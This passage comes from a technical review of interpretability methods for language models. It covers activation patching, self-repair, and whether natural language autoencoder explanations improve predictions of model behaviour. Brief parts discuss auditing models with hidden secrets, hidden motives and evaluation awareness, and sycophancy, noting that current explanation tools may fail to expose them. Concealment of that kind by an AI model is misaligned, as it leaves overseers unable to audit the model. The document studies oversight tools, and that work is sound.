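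If a model plans the end of a line, changing the plan should also affect the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering the features for a rhyme changed the intermediate words more than random sampling did, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters it did not.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's the plan?* that planning begins in smaller models, at around a billion parameters. They steered 23 models at a single token, either the line break or the last word before it, and changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But steering the last word can change what the next line has to rhyme with, so a new rhyme after such steering doesn't by itself show that the model had already planned the line's ending.

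### Windows of layers

Some well-known results that seem to locate information at one layer come from patching several layers together. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the subject of a sentence. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the average probability of the correct word was 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent with noise. Restoring the most effective single activation at the subject's last token raised the probability to 19.5 per cent, an $R$ of about 0.6.

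That figure is for a complete residual-stream vector. For MLP outputs, causal tracing normally restores a window of neighbouring layers, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out. In one of its graphs, each point shows the effect of restoring ten layers and is plotted at the middle of the window. A peak at layer 15 is therefore evidence about a block of layers around 15, and restoring layer 15 alone might have little effect.

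*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports examples in which patching a set of whitespace or punctuation tokens moved a model's output towards the answer it gave to a different prompt. These examples show that patching the whole set can change the output, but not how many of its tokens are needed. Baherwani and colleagues found no meaningful effect from patching single filler tokens, which also leaves that question open.

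*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) divides the positions in a more informative way, patching those where the clean and corrupted prompts have different tokens separately from those where the tokens match. If patching only the positions where the tokens match restores the answer, attention must already have carried the relevant information to them.

### Later layers that compensate

Noising can make an activation look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair when they removed single attention heads from models of various families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

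Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components were already opposing the signal in the normal run, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition. On this account, the components don't switch on in response to damage. Suppose a signal adds 3 points to the score and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the signal adds, so the signal's net contribution is 2 points. If a researcher deletes the signal, the later component has nothing to subtract, and the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This can make the component seem to have replaced the missing point.

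To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal gradually while four models judged statements true or false. They called the strength $\lambda$, with 1 for the normal run, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. If a later component $r$ waited for damage before responding, its contribution to the answer should stay flat and then rise. They found that it changed roughly in a straight line:

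$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a component that opposes the signal and positive for one that passes it on. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths reasonably well.

These components are mostly single neurons, which the researchers selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The balance between opposing and supporting components may differ elsewhere. But the straight line helps explain why different ways of removing a signal can give different results. Setting a component to zero, or to its average, gives $\lambda$ a value that varies from prompt to prompt. A small effect could mean that the signal has little influence, that other components offset it, or that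 the researcher changed it only slightly.

### States the model would never produce

An intervention can also change the behaviour by putting the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues gave a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, including the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They found that such states are also common in practice.

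Some of these states are harmless, but others can produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching part of an activation succeeded through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The paper provides test cases with known harmful interventions that can be used to score detection methods.

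A complete activation copied from a real run is natural by itself, but the surrounding activations still come from a different prompt. An activation steered or rebuilt by an NLA may be unnatural even by itself, which could be why some of the lines about the mouse were incoherent. One control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The activation rebuilt from the unedited description would be a closer control, since it contains similar reconstruction errors but should still lead the model to "rabbit".

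## Do the explanations predict what the model will do?

Overwriting an activation shows whether the model uses it. In a prediction test, the model runs unchanged and a reader uses the explanation to predict what it will do. If an activation is sufficient for a behaviour and its description is accurate and complete, the reader should predict that behaviour well.

The reader usually has the transcript too, and may be able to predict the model's behaviour from it alone. Many people who read a line about seeing a carrot and having to grab it would guess, without an NLA, that the next line ends in "rabbit". The useful measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better a reader predicts with the transcript and the explanation than with the transcript alone.

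Uplift is a matter of usable information. Let $X$ be the transcript, $h$ the activations and $Y$ the behaviour. The model computes $h$ from $X$, so $I(Y;h \mid X) = 0$, and someone with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the activations that they couldn't work out from the text. Real readers have limits. For a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$, the uplift is

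$$U = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, h)$$

It is positive only if the activations contain the results of some computation that these readers can't easily do themselves. When the reader gets a description, the description replaces $h$.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on behaviours nobody had planted in the model. One was a mistake Gemma-3-27B made about a line of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30, while removing all the code around the function made almost no difference. Gemma had apparently relied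 on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

An automated pipeline found thousands of such cases. It collected 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect each one. An agent then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collected 30 new responses to each version, and recorded how often the behaviour occurred.

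From each investigation, the researchers selected up to four edits and turned each one into a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out edits with results in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth testing. After removing claims with vague mechanisms, unreliable effects or several changes at once, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

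A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could call an interpretability tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, or choose up to 32 token positions per call and get an NLA description or the 15 most active sparse-autoencoder features at each. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

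The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement when they varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the positions per call from 16 to 64, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings.

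The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With NLA descriptions, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16 per cent of the claims where the edit mattered and 10 per cent of those where it didn't. More than four fifths of these changes were towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour, and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not. Opus 4.8 probably treated a description that omitted the edited feature as evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

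In one failure, an accurate-sounding description misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. NLA descriptions at that name mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default setting wouldn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions covered the token where Gemma wrote the name, not the part of the prompt it had copied the name from.

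The NLA descriptions helped in another case, where Gemma wrongly explained a piece of machine-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and nothing specific to the surroundings, so the predictor instead predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake when it saw the snippet alone, which it did.

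The NLA outputs almost never state what caused the behaviour. Across 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6 per cent). Applying the judge to every token of each transcript raised the share to 1.2 per cent. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but not whether one had caused the other, so the predictor had to guess.

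This may also be why the same tools work on model organisms. In a taboo model, the secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor only has to notice it. In these natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt among many other things, and an explanation that names it doesn't distinguish it from the rest.

The behaviours in this test all had causes that a simple prompt edit could reveal, so an auditor who could edit the prompt would not need an NLA to explain them. The result may not carry over to hidden motives or evaluation awareness, where no clean edit exists. But nobody can check the descriptions in those cases, so their failure in the cases that can be checked is a reason for caution.

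### Mathematics without written reasoning

When a model answers without showing its working, the transcript contains only the problem and the answer, so a description should have more to add. Two researchers tested this on about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions. The models had to answer immediately, and an NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer. Graders based on Claude Opus 4.7 then checked each description for the model's answer, method and intermediate results.

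The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of them. The NLA for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced little of use.

| What the description contained | Gemma, correct answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| the model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
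| some hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Wrong answers are a better test of the descriptions than right ones. A capable reader can predict a right answer by solving the problem, and can supply a sensible method too, but predicting a wrong answer requires knowing what this particular model did. The descriptions look much better when the model was right; when it was wrong, they almost never identified its answer or gave a coherent way of reaching it.

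In one exception, the description seemed to explain Gemma's mistake. Asked for the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. However, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same explanation from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Across Gemma's mistakes, Opus's explanations with and without the description were definitely the same in 61 per cent of comparisons.

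A verbalizer could make the same kind of guess. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent NLA descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions typically let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as accurately as the real one did, although a single invented description usually did worse. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method named in a description came from the model's computation. Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics test has a similar weakness, because its judge looks for a plausible method in any of five descriptions and would count one that the verbalizer had inferred from the type of problem.

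The NLAs also did poorly on details that determine the answer. In a problem about buying cans of soup for a dollar, the researchers varied the price of a can. For all three models, the average activation across these versions was a better estimate of each activation than the one rebuilt from the NLA's description. The NLA for Gemma did register the change in price, but its errors were larger than the differences between the activations.

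Some of the failures may come from the choice of layer. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 per cent of the time. A probe on the layer the NLA reads, about two thirds of the way up, did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35 per cent of the time. The researchers had little data for these probes, but the result suggests that Gemma may not have computed its answer by that layer.

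### Was the model misled by a hint?

In Bazzani and Mossing's hint test, a black square marks the right option in 30 questions, then a wrong option in the next one. The task is to predict whether Qwen3-8B would still give its wrong answer if the last square were removed.

To get reliable labels, the researchers had the model answer each final question five times with the square and five times without it, and kept only questions with the same answer in at least four of five attempts. This left 438 errors that the square caused and 438 that it didn't. A judge read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint caused the error. The judge was also given 48 labelled descriptions of other cases as examples.

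The AUROC rose during the first 100 training steps and stayed flat for the remaining 400, and the wider inputs didn't raise it either. In a similar-looking test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA had to reveal whether the squares marked correct or incorrect options, which a good description of the text includes. In the hint test, the explanation has to reveal what the model would have done with a different text.

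The judge in the hint test did not see the transcript, so the scores measure how informative the descriptions are on their own, not how much they add to what the transcript already shows. A reader with only the transcript might have predicted the model's behaviour as well or better from how hard the question was and how tempting the marked option looked.

### Identifying an activation and describing it correctly

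A description can be specific enough to pick out one activation among many and still be no help in deciding whether a given claim about that activation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured the two abilities separately, using the reconstructor $R$ of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate description $c$ into a vector, and the candidate's score was the cosine of the angle between this vector and the real activation:

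$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

In one test, the NLA's description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of activations from different conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another test compared the original description with copies that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The original scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 47.1 to 72.8 that includes chance.

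In a search among 40 activations, the altered copies still led to the right one 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals. The reconstructor was more sensitive to new wording than to a false statement. The false claim added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees.

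This was a small experiment on one NLA, with 35 conversations in the comparison of single claims. It also assumes that the NLA's original claims were true. Because NLAs make many false claims, both versions may have been wrong in some comparisons, which would push the result towards chance. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have checked them. Still, the result is a reason not to expect high reconstruction scores to lead to good predictions. If one explanation attributes Gemma's misreading of a function to its parameter names and another attributes it to the surrounding code, they also differ by one claim, and the NLA's training hardly rewards getting that claim right.

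### Why the explanations may not have helped

The relevant information might be at token positions or layers that the tools did not read. Unread positions alone don't explain the result on edited prompts, because when Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor the NLA's descriptions of every token at once, for transcripts of under 800 tokens, its predictions still didn't improve. But those descriptions all came from one layer, and the probes on Gemma's mathematics answers show how much a later layer can differ.

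Perhaps no activation contains the information needed to predict how an edit to the prompt will change the output. An activation records what the model computed for the prompt it received, and an edit produces a different prompt. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the two-bit XOR model outputs 1. So does a second model that computes $a$ OR $b$, which is 1 if either bit is 1, and the two models could have identical activations everywhere in the grid. If someone changes $b$ to 1, the XOR model's output becomes 0 and the OR model's stays at 1. A reader with a perfect description of the entire grid for the original input could not predict which will happen without knowing the weights or having seen the model handle other inputs. Bazzani and Mossing suggest a similar reason for the flat hint scores.

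A second experiment by Karvonen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge claims about its own behaviour, with each claim posed as a follow-up question to its own transcript. While answering, Qwen can attend to keys and values from every earlier token at every layer, which comes close to having access to the whole grid. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen. Llama could read only the text, yet it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The reverse experiment, with claims about Llama, gave the same result. If the grid contained much usable information about the effects of edits, each model should have been better than the other at predicting its own behaviour.

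But the researchers warn that both models may still have been learning how the target model generally behaves, and that an advantage for self-prediction could appear with more training. Li and colleagues (2026) did find one with the same two models, in the narrower setting of planted hints.

The information could also be present without the verbalizer mentioning it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the tokens just before a response could barely predict whether the model would answer A or B, with an AUROC of 0.55. In a test of sycophancy, a probe trained on the same activations the oracle read reached 0.77. The oracle may have failed to report information that was there, but the probe was scored on its own training data, so 0.77 is probably too high. The taboo and added-concept tests provide better evidence, because Bazzani and Mossing's scores on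 them kept rising for most of training. Training an NLA doesn't change the target model, so the information must already have been in those activations.

Finally, the descriptions may repeat what is already clear from the text. A judge found at least a suggestive clue in the NLA outputs for 47 per cent of the edits that mattered and 30 per cent of those that didn't. Predictions from these clues alone had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for predictions from the transcript on the same claims. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

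The best-known discoveries made with NLAs may have the same problem. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, including the replies in Russian, the miscalculating tool and the rhyming couplet, and described them to older Claude models without mentioning the causes. For each behaviour, the model's first three guesses included the cause reported in the paper in at least 60 per cent of attempts. This makes NLAs less impressive as a source of ideas, although an auditor with three guesses still needs evidence about which one is right.

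Redundancy only partly explains why the clues added nothing, because the transcript left plenty unexplained. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, predictions from the transcript alone had an AUROC of 0.87, which fell to 0.78 on the 933 claims where the predictor was unsure. The tools didn't improve predictions on those claims either. The information missing from the transcript may also be missing from the activations, or it may be in the activations but not in the descriptions. The published experiments don't show which.

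### A comparison with matched readers

Researchers could separate them by training several readers that differ only in what they receive. The readers would all start from the same language model and learn from the same claims about edited prompts for the same number of steps. Karvonen and colleagues' training set has 36,824 such claims for Qwen3-8B, and training on them was enough to bring that model's predictions close to those of Claude Opus 4.8. Every reader would get the transcript, so none would gain an advantage by recovering the text from the activations (text inversion).

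One reader gets no activations. Others get the same material plus one activation, one token position at all layers, one layer at all positions, or the whole grid of layers and positions. They receive the activations as vectors, so they don't depend on a verbalizer that might leave something out. Another reader gets only an NLA's description of the single activation. The transcripts would have to be short for the whole grid, because even 500 tokens at every fourth layer of Qwen3-8B would give a reader 4,500 vectors to process.

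The scores below are invented. They show the percentage of correct predictions on 1,000 new claims, half of them true. Each column is a different possible outcome of the experiment. We also assume that repeating the prompt edits with fresh responses reproduces 95 per cent of the labels, so no reader can be expected to score much above 95.

| Transcript plus | Wrong layer | Wrong position | In no activation | Present but unspoken | Plain from the text |
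|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 93 |
| description of one activation | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 93 |
| the activation itself | 71 | 70 | 69 | 82 | 94 |
| one position, all layers | 82 | 70 | 70 | 83 | 93 |
| one layer, all positions | 70 | 82 | 71 | 82 | 94 |
| whole grid | 83 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 93 |
| whole grid from another prompt | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 93 |

With 1,000 claims, a score of 70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. A gain of 12 points is well beyond chance.

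If adding layers at the same position raises the score from 70 to 82, the single activation came from the wrong layer, and an NLA for another layer might work. If adding positions at the same layer raises it, the researcher needs to read other tokens. It is also possible that only the full grid of layers and positions raises the score, because the prediction depends on combining two cells that share neither a position nor a layer. No NLA that reads one activation could provide that combination.

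In the "present but unspoken" column, the activation itself raises the score to 82, but its description leaves the score at 70. The verbalizer already receives the necessary information and has to learn to report it, so reading more of the grid would be wasted effort. A single-activation explanation would pass the test if the description also reached 82 and no readers that use more of the grid did better.

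If every reader scores near 70, the activations seem to be no help in explaining the remaining 25 points, and the researcher would have to study the weights or run the edited prompts. If readers score 93 from the transcript alone, an explanation can add almost nothing, and the experiment needs harder claims.

The last row is a control for extra computation. A reader given thousands of extra vectors does more computation, which might improve its predictions whatever the vectors contain. Researchers should therefore train a separate reader on grids from unrelated prompts. If it also reached 82, the gain would not come from the content of the activations. The reader with a description needs the same control. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalizers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, which fits the idea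 that they answer partly from their own knowledge.

Shuffling the positions tests whether the reader's performance depends on which token each activation belongs to. Suppose the reader with one layer at all positions scores 82. If a version trained on the same vectors in random order also scores 82, the information only has to be somewhere in the row, as with an assumption repeated throughout a passage. If the shuffled version scores only 72, the positions matter, for instance because the reader has to connect an edited word with the part of the reply it affects. The shuffle may not fully remove the order, because activations contain information about their own tokens and a good reader could use the transcript to partly restore it.

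Researchers could test whether the readers can find anything at all by planting an answer. They would add a vector for one of two concepts at a random token and layer, strong enough to influence the model's reply, and have the readers predict which concept the reply will favour. The transcript up to that point contains no trace of the vector, so a reader with only the text would be right 50 per cent of the time. The whole-grid reader's failure on the natural claims would mean little if it scored 55 per cent here, because it would also be missing information that is certainly present, but much more if it scored 97. A planted vector may stand out more than anything the model produces naturally, so the researchers should also weaken it step by step until the reader fails, to learn how faint a natural signal the comparison could have missed.
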